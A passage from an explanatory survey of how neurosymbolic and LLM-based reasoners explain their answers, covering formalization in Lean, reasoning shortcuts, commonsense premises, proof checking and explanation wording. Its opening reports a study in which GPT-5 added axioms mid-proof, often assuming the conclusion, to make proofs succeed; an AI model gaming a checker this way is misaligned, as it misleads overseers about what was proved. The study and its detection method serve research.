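Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested whether language models distort formulas to make a proof succeed. They asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to formalize and prove 303 problems in Lean, a language whose checker verifies every step of a proof. When the models wrote the formulas and proof together, they mostly reported failure rather than distort the formulas to get a proof.

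In another setup, the language model had to finalise its formulas before starting the proof. GPT-5 still added new axioms during the proof in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases that Kim and colleagues analysed, it had assumed the conclusion. Comparing the axioms before and after the proof stage is enough to catch this.

Mistranslations are harder to catch. In one problem, DeepSeek-R1 turned "a design by Max" into the predicate `Adores`, as if Max merely liked the design, and gave the wrong answer. The language model that Kim and colleagues used as a judge missed the change. A reader who saw only the formal proof would have had no reason to question `Adores`.

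Correct answers don't rule out such errors either, because wrong formulas can still lead to the right conclusion, as Brunello and colleagues point out. A useful test is to try to prove the statement and, separately, its negation. If both proofs succeed, either the premises contradict each other or at least one translation is wrong. This happened on 7 to 11 of the 203 FOLIO problems, depending on the setup, mostly because of mistakes in the benchmark.

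### Reasoning shortcuts

In hybrids where a neural network supplies the symbols, training can leave a symbol with the wrong meaning. The standard example is a driving system with this rule:

`stop ↔ (pedestrian ∨ red_light)`

Developers usually train such a system only on the correct actions, because labelling every pedestrian and traffic light is expensive. Suppose the network activates `red_light` whenever there is a pedestrian. The car still stops, so training doesn't correct the mistake, but the trace will wrongly show a red light as the reason. If developers reuse the network in an ambulance that is allowed to pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive on towards the pedestrian.

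*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* describes an even simpler case. A network is given three images of digits and trained only on the constraint that the first two digits add up to the third. It can satisfy this constraint by labeling every image as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0, and the arithmetic in the trace would then be correct every time.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, give a formal account. Let g be the true symbols for an input, β the rules that turn symbols into an answer, and α the map from the true symbols to the ones the network outputs. The network fits the training data perfectly if:

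β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

The intended α leaves every symbol unchanged. Any other α that meets the condition is a reasoning shortcut. We can count the shortcuts if each input has one true set of symbols and each set of symbols has one answer.

The driving rule has four combinations of pedestrian and red light. "Neither" must map to itself, or the car would stop for no reason. Each of the other three can map to any of the three, since they all mean "stop". That makes 3³ = 27 maps, of which 26 are shortcuts, even if the training data contains every combination. If the answer were the number 2 × pedestrian + red_light, each combination would have its own answer and there would be no shortcuts.

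The choice of training examples also matters. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learns digits from only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 and still get both sums right. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 rules this out, because the first forces the network to read 5 correctly and the other sums then determine the remaining digits.

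Developers can therefore look for shortcuts before training. A tool called countrss estimates how many a task allows. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) provides algorithms to check whether a task has any shortcuts and to repair it if it does. It also proves that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is co-NP-complete, like Wurm's problem of checking rules against a network, so a full check may be impractical for large tasks.

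### How often shortcuts occur, and what reduces them

In 2023, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues tested three hybrid designs: DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks. For each design, they trained networks until they had 30 that fitted the task almost perfectly. When the task was to decide whether three bits contain an odd number of ones, every network had learned a shortcut. When it was to add two handwritten digits, 96.7%, 82.9% and 100% of the networks had, respectively. The training data covered every combination of bits or digits, so more data of the same kind would not have helped.

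When the network had to process each bit or digit separately, the shortcuts disappeared. This works well for digits in separate images, but in a street scene somebody first has to separate the pedestrian from the traffic light.

Separate processing also failed when the training data was incomplete. In one test, the networks trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. In another, they trained on only three pairs. The table gives their F1 scores for recognizing digits. A score of 100% means the network found every case of a digit and never mistook another digit for it.

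| Training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pairs, sums only | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| The same, with digit labels | 0.1% | 21.5% | 0.2% |
| The same, with digit labels and a penalty for neglecting some digits | 88.0% | 41.5% | 98.6% |
| 3 pairs, sums only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 3 pairs, products only | 37.6% | 76.1% | 78.1% |
| 3 pairs, sums and products | 99.8% | 99.8% | 98.3% |

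In the first row, the networks recognized almost no digits, yet their F1 scores for the sums were 85.1%, 99.3% and 98.1%. Labels for the digits helped little alone but much more when combined with a penalty that pushes the network to use all the digits. The extra task was the most effective remedy here, because few wrong readings give both the right sum and the right product. Outside arithmetic, it may be hard to find a second task that separates the symbols as well.

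On real driving scenes, DeepProbLog scored 71.4% for the actions and 39.4% for the 21 symbols it infers them from. Training it on labels for the symbols raised the symbol score to 60.5% but lowered the action score to 68.2%. Choosing between the two versions by action score alone would therefore favor the one with worse explanations.

Another approach leaves the shortcuts in place and tries to make the network less confident about the affected symbols. In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) train several networks that all give good answers but disagree as much as possible about the symbols, then average their predictions. If one network labels both pedestrians and red lights `red_light` and another labels both `pedestrian`, the average is 50% for each symbol. Confidence stays high for green lights, which both networks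 recognize.

This reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy for DeepProbLog's symbols from 69% to 37% on a digit task, and from 84% to 58% on the driving data. These gaps are still large, so high confidence in a symbol is not enough to trust it. The uncertainty is more useful for deciding what to label. On a task with coloured shapes, the networks recognized over 90% of the symbols correctly after people labelled the 50 most uncertain objects, whereas accuracy levelled off at about 75% when the objects were chosen at random.

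Renaming a network's symbols can correct some wrong labels without changing the network itself. If it always calls a 0 "1" and a 1 "0", swapping the names fixes every trace. But if it uses `red_light` for both red lights and pedestrians, no new name can distinguish them. The 2025 overview by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues finds no remedy that works everywhere, and none of the methods tested on the driving data had removed all the shortcuts.

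### Are hybrids interpretable by design?

Advocates of hybrid reasoners often present them as interpretable by design because every decision has to pass through named symbols, so people can see which symbols it depended on and correct the wrong ones. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* accepts this for hybrids in general, but only if the symbolic reasoning is not too complex and the symbols mean the same thing in the neural and symbolic parts.

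The most important condition is that the symbols mean what their names say, and a design alone can't guarantee it. The driving network's decisions passed through 21 named symbols, as the argument requires, but the names were still unreliable. Whether the condition holds depends on the particular trained network and its inputs, so it has to be tested each time. Concept bottleneck models train the symbols directly on human labels, but training on answers was attractive because it didn't need those labels. Newer versions get the labels from a pretrained network and may inherit its mistakes.

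CoRg wouldn't qualify even if all its symbols were correct, because its scorer makes the choice. But it is not exposed to reasoning shortcuts of this kind, because its prover gets its symbols from a fixed parser and fixed dictionaries, and training can't change what they mean.

### Inspect a sample before trusting a trace

The practical remedy is to compare a sample of symbols with the inputs they came from:

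1. Write down what each symbol is supposed to mean, for example "a red traffic light is visible".
2. Draw inputs for which the system switched the symbol on, and others for which it didn't.
3. Add inputs that separate symbols with the same consequences, such as pedestrians without red lights and red lights without pedestrians.
4. Show each input to a person who doesn't know the system's output, and ask whether the statement is true.
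5. Count the disagreements for each symbol separately.

The third step matters most for detecting shortcuts. If most of the sampled scenes contain both a pedestrian and a red light, a network that confuses the two will pass the test.

For CoRg or a system with a language model, the input is a sentence and the person checks its formula. Pronouns, negations, quantifiers and words with several senses deserve the most attention because the errors described above occurred there. A second person should check some of the formulas, since even the experts who worked on FOLIO made many errors.

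If a symbol passes on all of 50 randomly drawn inputs, its error rate is below about 6%, with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 inputs. If a trace depends on five symbols and each is independently right 95% of the time, all five are right only 77% of the time.

Developers should repeat the check whenever they retrain the network, because the new version may have learned a different shortcut with the same accuracy. They should also repeat it before reusing the symbols under new rules, as in the ambulance example.

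## Supply the commonsense knowledge that the explanation lacks

A trace can be complete, and all its symbols can mean what their names say, without the result explaining much. For the frozen pond, CoRg's trace leads to the statement that freezing involves cooling. This is true, but it gives no reason why people would skate, as CoRg's developers themselves pointed out. An argument for skating needs premises like these:

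1. When a pond freezes over, a layer of ice covers it.
2. If a pond stays frozen all winter, the ice is thick enough to carry people.
3. People can skate on ice that carries them.
4. Where people can skate, some of them usually do.
5. Boats can't float on a pond covered with ice, so people don't usually bring them there.

Premise 2 uses the phrase "for the winter", which the derivation of "cooling" leaves out. Premise 5 is about the rejected answer. Without this premise, the argument shows that skating is likely, but not that it is more likely than boats.

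CoRg's taxonomic axioms can't supply any of this. They have the form `∀x (A(x) → B(x))`, so they only add a more general label to something already there. From `pond(a)` the prover can derive `lake(a)`, but not that anybody skates. All the taxonomic axioms would be true even in a world with a frozen pond where nobody has ever skated. Every pond there is still a lake, and every act of figure skating is still an act of skating, because there are none of either. The axioms therefore can't imply that somebody skates, and adding more of WordNet's links between general and specific terms wouldn't change that.

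The axiom about cooling goes further because it introduces a new event. But it describes what freezing consists of, while the missing premises are mostly about what people can do and tend to do.

Commonsense premises are also hard to write in first-order logic, which has no word for "usually". Suppose we add the axioms "people bring boats to every pond" and "nobody brings boats to a frozen pond". For a frozen pond these contradict each other, and a contradiction implies every statement, including both answers to the question. To avoid this, the first axiom has to exclude frozen ponds, along with every other exception that somebody thinks of later.

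### Can readers fill the gap themselves?

Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, argue that an explanation needs reasoning over background knowledge as well as a list of relevant features. They call a system comprehensible if it outputs symbols, such as words, along with its decision, and leaves the user to work out how they are related. They object that users with different background knowledge may explain the same decision differently. They would add a reasoning engine that produces the line of reasoning itself by combining the symbols with a knowledge base.

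CoRg has a reasoning engine and a knowledge base, but its explanation of the frozen pond is still inadequate. The knowledge base also has to contain the right relations.

One could object that readers already know people skate on ice and would be bored to see it spelled out. Doran and colleagues lend this some support, since they accept that a complete explanation may not be desirable, as when a doctor gives a patient a simplified account of a diagnosis. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) likewise treats understanding as a matter of degree that depends partly on what the reader already knows. For example, "Freezing involves cooling" might be enough of a hint for someone in Finland but useless to a child in Singapore.

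This reply explains why skating is the better answer, but not why CoRg chose it. A doctor who leaves out a step can usually supply it when the patient asks, but CoRg has no such step to supply. Readers who supply the missing link to ice themselves will credit the system with knowledge it lacks. If CoRg had picked the boats, a willing reader could have justified that answer too, by thinking of iceboats, which sail across frozen lakes on runners.

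Readers may also disagree about the missing premises. *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense* (2026) makes this disagreement part of the calculation. If S is the set of stated premises and L(R) is what person R takes for granted, the probability of a conclusion c is an average over people:

P(c) = average over all people R of (1 if S and L(R) together imply c, otherwise 0)

If, hypothetically, 27 of 30 people accept premises that lead from the frozen pond to skating, the estimate is 0.9. Someone who grew up with warnings about thin ice might reject premise 2. Writing the premises down at least lets that reader see which one they disagree with.

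### Take the premises from a knowledge graph

CoRg's developers hoped to find everyday knowledge in ConceptNet, much of which people wrote by hand. Its facts are triples of a subject, a relation and an object. The simplest translation of (dog, hasA, fur) into logic is `hasA(dog, fur)`, but this only relates two names. A prover that has derived `dog(a)` for some particular dog can't do anything with it. Schon and colleagues therefore suggest turning a triple (s, p, o) into a rule:

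`∀x (s(x) → ∃y (p(x,y) ∧ o(y)))`

For the example, this means that every dog has some fur, and the prover can apply it to `a`.

They tried the idea on paper with the first COPA question. Its premise is "My body cast a shadow over the grass", and the task is to choose the cause, either that the sun was rising or that the grass was cut. ConceptNet has the triple (sun, Causes, light), so the prover can get from the sun to light. Another edge connects light and shadow, but its formula starts from the shadow:

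`∀x (shadow(x) → ∃y (R(x,y) ∧ light(y)))`

R stands for the relation on that edge. The prover can use this rule to get from a shadow to light, but not from light to a shadow. A person looking at the graph sees a path from "sun" to "shadow", but the prover cannot get past "light".

A possible repair is to generate a second formula for the same edge, in the opposite direction:

`∀x (light(x) → ∃y (maysituate(x,y) ∧ shadow(y)))`

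The prover can now derive a shadow from the sun. But reversing a rule often makes it false. The reverse of the rule about dogs would be that all fur belongs to some dog, which is false because cats have fur too. This might do little harm to CoRg's scorer, which would receive only the extra word "dog", but an explanation would present the false rule as a reason. The two formulas for light and shadow can also trigger each other. The prover derives a shadow from light, then more light from that shadow, and if it creates a new name each time, it can continue until it runs out of time.

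ConceptNet's size is also a problem. The node "sun" has 1,637 edges, 1,000 of them outgoing, and "shadow" has 1,025. If every node had 1,000 outgoing edges, there would be a million possible two-step chains from each node. Schon and colleagues planned to drop some of ConceptNet's roughly 40 relations, such as those that point to web pages or concern other languages. They would then apply the axiom selection methods already described and keep only triples whose object is similar to a word in the question. For the shadow question, this would keep (sun, Causes, light) and drop (sun, IsA, star).

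Even a suitable triple would not supply all the missing knowledge. Suppose ConceptNet links ice to skating by the relation "used for". The triple would translate to the rule that every piece of ice, including the ice in a drink, is used for some skating. This would give CoRg the connection it lacks, but not the condition that the ice has to be thick, or any comparison with boats.

### Ask people for them

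A person can supply the exact premise that a proof needs if the system asks the right question. CORGI, a conversational prover from 2020, was an early attempt at this, and it works backwards from the user's goal. In one dialogue from *Conversational Neuro-Symbolic Commonsense Reasoning*, the user wants a reminder to bring an umbrella if it is going to rain, to stay dry. CORGI asks how it would know that the user stays dry, and the user replies, "If I have my umbrella." CORGI then asks how it would know that the user has the umbrella. The user replies that they will have it if CORGI reminds them, which completes the chain from the action to the goal.

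The developers tested this on 28 people, four of whom knew the system well. Each person worked through 10 commands, which took about 20 minutes. CORGI had only 228 facts and rules of its own. The table gives the share of tasks for which it found a proof.

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Without the users' answers | 0% | 0% |
| With the users' answers | 15.61% | 35.00% |
| With the answers and perfect matching of symbols | 21.62% | 45.71% |

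The successful dialogues depended on the users' answers, but most dialogues failed. Many failures had little to do with common sense. For a reminder to close the windows during a storm, CORGI asked "How do I know if 'I keep my home dry'?" and one user replied "if the floor is not wet". The answer is sensible, but it gives a sign of a dry home, and CORGI needed a cause. "What would keep your home dry?" might have worked better. Another user explained in one sentence that a reminder about a water shut-off would allow them to fill bottles. This was the missing knowledge, but the parser expected it in two steps.

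Current language models would easily interpret that sentence, so these success rates are mainly of historical interest. A 2021 successor, *Conversational Multi-Hop Reasoning with Neural Commonsense Knowledge and Symbolic Logic Rules*, already reported a 35% higher success rate, with more context-aware questions.

Two answers could be enough for the frozen pond. People skate on it if it has thick ice, and it has thick ice if it has been frozen all winter. One should ask the same questions about the boats, because a cooperative person will try to complete any chain the system asks about.

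Storing the answers for later questions would make sense. CORGI's users contributed 96 rules, but only 31 were different, so about two thirds repeated what somebody else had already entered. CORGI kept each user's rules separate because sharing them raises privacy problems and can cause conflicts between users.

### Let a language model propose them

Logicians call an argument with unstated premises an enthymeme, and a language model can suggest the missing premises in seconds. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, give the example of a forecast of rain (r) and the advice to take an umbrella (u). The advice doesn't follow from r alone, but it does once the premise r → u is added.

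In their system, a language model receives the stated premise and the claim and writes one to three statements that lead from the premise to the claim. A parser turns all the sentences into logic, and a solver tests whether the claim follows. The solver treats two parts of the formulas as the same if their wording is similar enough. The system was tested on 250 cases from each of two benchmarks, and in all of these cases the claim should follow. The table gives the share in which the solver found that it did.

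| Added premises | ANLI (short stories) | ARCT (arguments) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 27.6% |
| The benchmark's own | 52.0% | 29.2% |
| One generated step | 62.4% | 48.0% |
| Two generated steps | 66.0% | 49.6% |
| Three generated steps | 71.6% | 56.0% |

The row without added premises gives reason to doubt the others. In one of the ANLI stories, the premise is that Jane was a professor teaching piano, and the claim is that she spent the morning drinking coffee and reading. The premise doesn't imply the claim. If the solver found that the claim followed in about half of such cases, the matching must have been very loose. Longer chains also give the solver more text to match. When Feng and Hunter mixed in misleading premises, the best F1 score for detecting valid arguments on ANLI was 0.67, which a system would also get by calling every argument valid on a balanced test.

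A stricter approach uses exact proofs and sends failures back to the language model. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, call their system Explanation-Refiner. It works as follows:

1. The language model translates the sentences of an explanation into axioms, and the premise and conclusion into a theorem. Isabelle, a program that checks proofs, reports any syntax errors for it to correct.
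2. The language model outlines a proof, and Isabelle checks the steps.
3. If a step fails, the system removes sentences that the proof doesn't use and sends the failed step back. The language model then rewrites the explanation or adds a premise.
4. The cycle repeats until the proof succeeds, up to ten times.

The failed step shows where knowledge is missing. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the premise is that a man and a woman sit on a park bench, and the conclusion is that there are people outside. The explanation adds only that the two are at the park. Isabelle verifies the steps about the man and the woman but stops at "outside", because no axiom connects being at a park with being outdoors. In the frozen pond example, it would also stop between the ice and the skating.

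With GPT-4, the 2024 system raised the share of explanations that passed from 36% to 84% for everyday scenes (the e-SNLI benchmark). On two sets of science questions, the share rose from 12% to 55% (QASC) and from 2% to 37% (WorldTree). The 2025 version, Faithful-Refiner, analyses the grammar of a sentence before translating it and gives more detailed feedback. *Decompose-and-Formalise* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2026) then introduced LLM-TP Tree, which splits an explanation into a tree of small steps, checks them from the bottom up and repairs only those that fail. The table compares the three systems when they use versions of the language model DeepSeek-V3.

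| Benchmark | Explanation-Refiner | Faithful-Refiner | LLM-TP Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 69% | 95% | – |
| QASC | 38% | 90% | – |
| WorldTree | 31% | 73% | – |
| FOLIO | 62.3% | 81.2% | 92.6% |
| EntailmentBank | 26.7% | 48.0% | 71.3% |

These percentages measure how often the conclusion followed from the final explanation, not whether the explanation was true. A premise of the form r → u completes any proof, so "if a pond freezes over, people bring boats to it" would pass as easily as "if a pond freezes over, people skate on it".

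Searching forwards from the known facts can make this less likely. In *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (2026), the language model receives two established statements, proposes a third that follows from them by common sense, and scores how likely the new rule is to be common sense. A solver adds the results to the problem and tests whether the question's statement or its negation now follows. The rules still come from a language model, but each one has to start from established statements, so a premise is less likely to be made up to fit the answer.

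### Divide the work between proof and judgement

The loop in Explanation-Refiner keeps changing an explanation until it passes. Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, instead discard the steps that fail and let the language model's judgement stand in most cases. Their system decides whether a statement is true, false or uncertain given a set of premises:

1. The language model writes a proof as a series of small steps, noting for each step which premises or earlier steps it depends on. It also gives its own verdict.
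2. A theorem prover checks every step separately and keeps only those that it can prove.
3. If the verdict is "true" or "false", it stands. If the verdict is "uncertain", the prover tries to derive the statement, and then its negation, from the premises and the proved steps. If either attempt succeeds, the verdict changes accordingly.

The table gives the average accuracy over five language models. In the second column, the model reasons in plain text. In the third, it translates the whole problem into logic and a prover solves it.

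| Benchmark | Plain reasoning | Whole problem in logic | New system, before step 3 | New system, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 80.9% | 77.5% | 82.4% | 88.4% |
| ProverQA | 65.0% | 71.5% | 65.0% | 78.8% |
| ProofWriter | 87.0% | 97.2% | 87.4% | 96.8% |
| PrOntoQA | 99.5% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |

On FOLIO and ProverQA, the harder benchmarks, the best earlier method reached 83.1% and 73.9%. The gain is possible because language models often stop too early. On the three benchmarks that allow "uncertain", 93% of the steps they proposed passed the check, but on ProverQA they answered "uncertain" for 47.4% of the statements that were true or false. The prover could then finish many of these proofs. It corrected 326 wrong verdicts and made 19 right ones wrong.

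Letting the prover also overrule the language model's confident verdicts would have changed only 10 to 15 of 2,500 verdicts, depending on the set-up, and made the results slightly worse. Keeping the unproved steps would have increased the number of spoiled verdicts from 19 to 89. Checking individual steps is therefore worthwhile, but there is little reason to let the prover overrule the language model when the model is confident.

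The system's answers come from two sources. In 378 of 4,085 runs, or about 9%, the prover changed the verdict, and its proof is the source of the answer. In the rest, the language model's own verdict stood, whether or not its steps passed. Canoğlu and Qara don't assume that the proved steps reflect how the language model reached its verdict, so an explanation should state whether the answer came from the prover or the language model. The share of steps that passed is still useful as a measure of confidence. On FOLIO, the language models' own verdicts were right 87.4% of the time when all the steps passed, and 78.5% when only some did.

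The system uses only the premises it is given, so it can't supply missing commonsense knowledge. For the frozen pond, the correct verdict on skating would be "uncertain", because nothing about skating follows from the text alone. The system could check an argument from the five premises above, but only if somebody added them first.

### Check that an added premise is true

An example from LLM-TP Tree shows how a proof can succeed on a bad premise. Rosa's father is a building contractor, and contractors oversee construction sites. The goal is to prove that Rosa is the daughter of someone responsible for overseeing traffic. The language model added the missing premise that anyone responsible for overseeing a construction site is also responsible for overseeing traffic. The proof then succeeded, although many contractors have nothing to do with traffic.

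Quan and colleagues found few such errors in the output of Explanation-Refiner. People who read the repaired explanations found no factual errors for e-SNLI or WorldTree. For QASC, they found errors in 1.82% of GPT-4's explanations and 2.27% of GPT-3.5's, or one explanation for each model. The typical mistake was overgeneralisation, as in "All tetrapods are defined to have four limbs", which is wrong about snakes. But these explanations started from sentences that people had written, so premises that a language model generates from scratch may well be worse.

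Faithful-Refiner tests for contradictions by replacing the conclusion with "False" and trying to prove it. If the proof succeeds, the axioms contradict each other, and any conclusion would follow from them. This would catch the two axioms about boats on ponds. The test is worth running every time, since 41 of the 52 wrong changes that the prover made in *Prove What You Can* came from contradictory formulas. The test can't catch a premise that is false but consistent with the others, such as the one about traffic.

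In another check, a language model judges whether each "all" or "some" in the formulas fits commonsense knowledge. When Quan and colleagues removed this check, the share of QASC explanations that passed with DeepSeek-V3 rose from 90% to 93%, but people who inspected the formulas found more errors in the use of "all" and "some". Because a higher pass rate can accompany worse premises, pass rate is a poor measure for choosing between systems.

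Another test is to ask the language model for premises that lead to the rejected answer, with as many attempts as it had for the chosen one. For the boats, it would have to suggest something like iceboats or a pond that thaws at noon. If those premises look about as reasonable as the ones for skating, the argument gives no good reason to prefer skating. Someone who hasn't seen the system's answer should judge both sets, because knowing the answer makes its premises look better. For specialised subjects, that person needs to be an expert, as Quan and colleagues acknowledge.

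### Check that it played a part in the decision

A true premise may have played no part in the decision. If a language model adds "people can skate on thick ice" after CoRg has chosen skating, the premise can't be part of the reason for that choice, because neither Hyper nor the scorer received it. Adding it makes the explanation more plausible but not faithful. Checking the proof can't expose this problem, because a proof shows only that the conclusion follows from the premises.

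For CoRg, the way to make the premise count is to add it before the decision:

1. Write the new premises as axioms, add them to the background knowledge, and run the test for contradictions.
2. Give Hyper the same new axioms for the premise and for both answers, then run the scorer again.
3. Look in the trace for facts that depend on the new axioms, such as one about ice.
4. Remove the new axioms one at a time and see whether the margin between skating and boats changes.

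If the trace contains no such facts, Hyper didn't use the axioms. If it contains them but the margin stays the same, the resulting words had no effect on the scorer. The new knowledge had an influence only if the margin changes, and then only on the new decision, so the explanation of the original choice still doesn't include the ice. Even a changed margin wouldn't show that the scorer used the logic of the argument, since it still receives only words.

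When a language model picks the answer itself, the relevant knowledge may already be in its weights, where nobody can simply delete it. A tester can instead contradict it in the question, for example by adding that the ice on this pond is too thin to stand on. If the system still chooses skating, the premise about thick ice probably didn't matter. If it switches, the answer depends on that premise, at least when the text mentions it. This is weaker evidence than deleting an axiom, because the added sentence could affect the answer in other ways. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead, such as one about the colour of the ice, provides a comparison.

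## Word the explanation and test it on readers

After the tracing and testing, a developer has the material for an explanation, but it is still a set of formulas and scores. Turning it into text takes four steps:

1. Drop the facts that are only bookkeeping.
2. Merge steps that a reader doesn't need to see separately.
3. Add the comparison with the rejected answer.
4. Write the sentences, using templates or a language model.

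### From the trace to an outline

For the frozen pond, the trace of the word "cooling" consists of four facts:

`n1froze(sK2)`
`instance(sK2, Freezing)`
`instance(sK5(sK2), Cooling)`
`subProcess(sK5(sK2), sK2)`

A program can replace `sK2` with "the freezing" and `sK5(sK2)` with "the cooling". The second fact then adds nothing for a reader, because it only maps the word "froze" to the ontology's term for it. It can be omitted, but a note should keep the dictionary sense that KnEWS chose for "froze", since a wrong sense would make this step lead to the wrong concept.

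The deduction engine itself adds some bookkeeping steps. *In the Head of the Beholder*, by Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, gives the example of a reasoner that infers "nothing is both a B and a C" from "nothing is both a C and a B" just to make two formulas match.

The last two facts about the pond come from a single use of one axiom, so the clause "freezing involves cooling" can cover both. Longer proofs need a general rule for merging steps. *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2022) describes proof tools that can replace a premise with the premises it came from, as long as the merged step has no more premises than before.

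This rule is cautious. Suppose a prover derives that a pond is a lake, and then that it is a body of water. The second step has two premises: the fact that the pond is a lake and the axiom that lakes are bodies of water. Merging the steps would give three premises (the original fact about the pond and two axioms), so the rule keeps them separate. A looser rule that counted only facts would merge any such chain, however long, and hide all its axioms, including implausible ones.

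Condensing a proof makes it shorter but can make individual steps harder. Alrabbaa and colleagues compared detailed and condensed proofs of 327 conclusions from published ontologies. The detailed proofs were 90% larger on average, and their average step was 10% simpler. But their hardest step was on average 29% more complex than the hardest step in the condensed proofs, which suggests that condensing had hidden difficult inferences inside larger steps.

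The outline now reads "The pond froze over, and freezing involves cooling". Most people would take this as a reason for skating. But in the invented deletion test, "pond" put skating ahead, and "cooling" slightly favoured boats.

An answer to "Why skating and not boats?" therefore has to start from skating's lead over boats in score, not from the trace. It should name the words whose removal changes that lead and say whether the lead grows or shrinks. It can leave out words that raise both scores equally, unless readers would expect them to matter, as with "winter".

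### Two versions of the same explanation

A template is a sentence with gaps that a program fills from the trace and the test results:

`The system chose "{answer}" ({score}) over "{other}" ({score}).`
`Without the word "{word}", {result}.`
`The word "{word}" comes from {source}.`

For the frozen pond, using the invented scores, the templates would produce something like this:

> The system chose "people skate on the pond" (0.62) over "people bring boats to the pond" (0.58). Without the word "pond", it would have chosen boats (0.60 to 0.57). Skating would still have led by 0.04 without "winter" and by 0.05 without "cooling". "Cooling" comes from the sentence "The pond froze over for the winter" and the rule "every freezing involves some cooling".

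A language model with the same outline might write:

> The system chose skating over boats by a narrow margin, mainly because of the word "pond". It would have made the same choice without the word "winter". Because freezing involves cooling, the scorer also received the word "cooling", which slightly favoured boats.

The second version is shorter and easier to follow. But a language model trained on a lot of text about frozen ponds could easily add "since the pond had turned to solid ice". That clause would bring back the pleasant but false explanation, and readers couldn't tell from the sentence that the model had added it.

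### Templates: Moxia

*Moxia* (Bruno, 2026) describes a system for mathematics problems that relies entirely on recorded steps. A language model may rewrite a problem in a fixed short format but never solves it. A routine written for that type of problem calculates the answer and records its steps, and a separate program turns the record into prose. That program has no access to the problem or to a language model, so it can't add a step.

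One problem is to count the ways seven people can sit at a round table if no two of three particular people are neighbours. The language model supplies only the numbers 7 and 3. The routine first counts 6 ways to seat the other four people. This leaves four gaps, and there are 24 ways to put the three into different gaps, so the routine multiplies 6 by 24 to get 144. The explanation consists of these steps. If a routine applies a formula in one step, the explanation is a single line.

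Moxia answered 4,780 of 5,000 test problems correctly and gave no answer to the other 220. Bruno built the routines around the benchmark's problem types, so the result measures how much of the benchmark they cover, not how the system would do on unfamiliar problems. Of the correct answers, 4,770 came with an explanation. Of the other ten, three came from a fallback method that records no derivation, and seven came from routines that could not produce a derivation for that problem. Moxia marks these ten explanations as unavailable, whereas a language model would almost certainly have written them anyway.

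The guarantee covers the last stage only. If the language model had copied 4 instead of 3, Moxia would have explained the solution to a different problem, and explained it faithfully. People also wrote the code that records the steps, and such code can contain mistakes. Moxia attaches formal theorems to many of its answers, and the first attempt to check them all found seven that failed. Two of those were false statements next to correct answers. (Bruno repaired all seven before the release.)

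Templates also take a lot of work. Moxia has 5,741 routines, each with its own derivation. CoRg would need a template for every ontology relation a reader might see, such as `subProcess`, although a default template could print the axiom itself for rare relations.

### Language models: Delta1

*Δ1-LLM* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a pipeline that combines language models with a theorem generator called Δ1 (Delta1). A language model first extracts a list of statements from a text. Δ1 builds contradictions from the list, with proofs, and a language model then explains each contradiction and suggests a remedy.

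In a medical example, the text explains that infections tend to raise the white blood cell count, that a high count often comes with fever, and that a patient with both fever and an infection typically needs antibiotics. The list has four statements: infection, high count, fever and antibiotics. Δ1 puts them into a fixed pattern:

- x₁
- if x₁, then x₂
- if x₁ and x₂, then x₃
- if x₁, x₂ and x₃, then x₄
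- not all of x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄

The top four lines imply all four statements, but under the last line they cannot all be true. This contradiction comes from the pattern, since the medical text contains nothing like the last line and a patient with all four conditions is ordinary. Any four statements put into the pattern would produce the same contradiction, including "the pond freezes", "ice forms", "people skate" and "people enjoy it".

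The sample explanations nevertheless present the result as a discovery about medicine. According to one, the need for antibiotics is inconsistent with the other conditions, and the suggested remedy is to require a further test or a doctor's approval. In another, about company policies, the language model concluded that full transparency and strict privacy are logically incompatible under the current rules. But Δ1 never received those rules and works only from the list of statements.

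Xu and colleagues argue that every explanation is grounded in a proof. The proofs are valid, but the claims about antibiotics and privacy go well beyond them. Xu and colleagues report no test of whether the wording matches the proofs. They call the medical explanations illustrative and list the limited diversity of their human evaluation as a limitation.

A language model's wording is easier to check when the model explains one step at a time. In *Natural Language Translation of Formal Proofs through Informalization of Proof Steps*, Hattrori, Matsuzaki and Fujiwara (2025) have a model translate each step of a formal proof and then summarise the translations along the structure of the proof. A person can compare each sentence with the step it came from before the summary combines them. The researchers compared the output with the original proofs from an undergraduate textbook.

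### Check the wording by rebuilding the trace

If an explanation is faithful, it should be possible to recover the facts of the trace from the text alone. Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, turn this idea into a test. One neural network words a formal record C, a second network rebuilds a record C′ from the words, and an ordinary program compares the two. If F(C) is the set of facts in a record, the program calculates:

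soundness = |F(C) ∩ F(C′)| / |F(C′)|

completeness = |F(C) ∩ F(C′)| / |F(C)|

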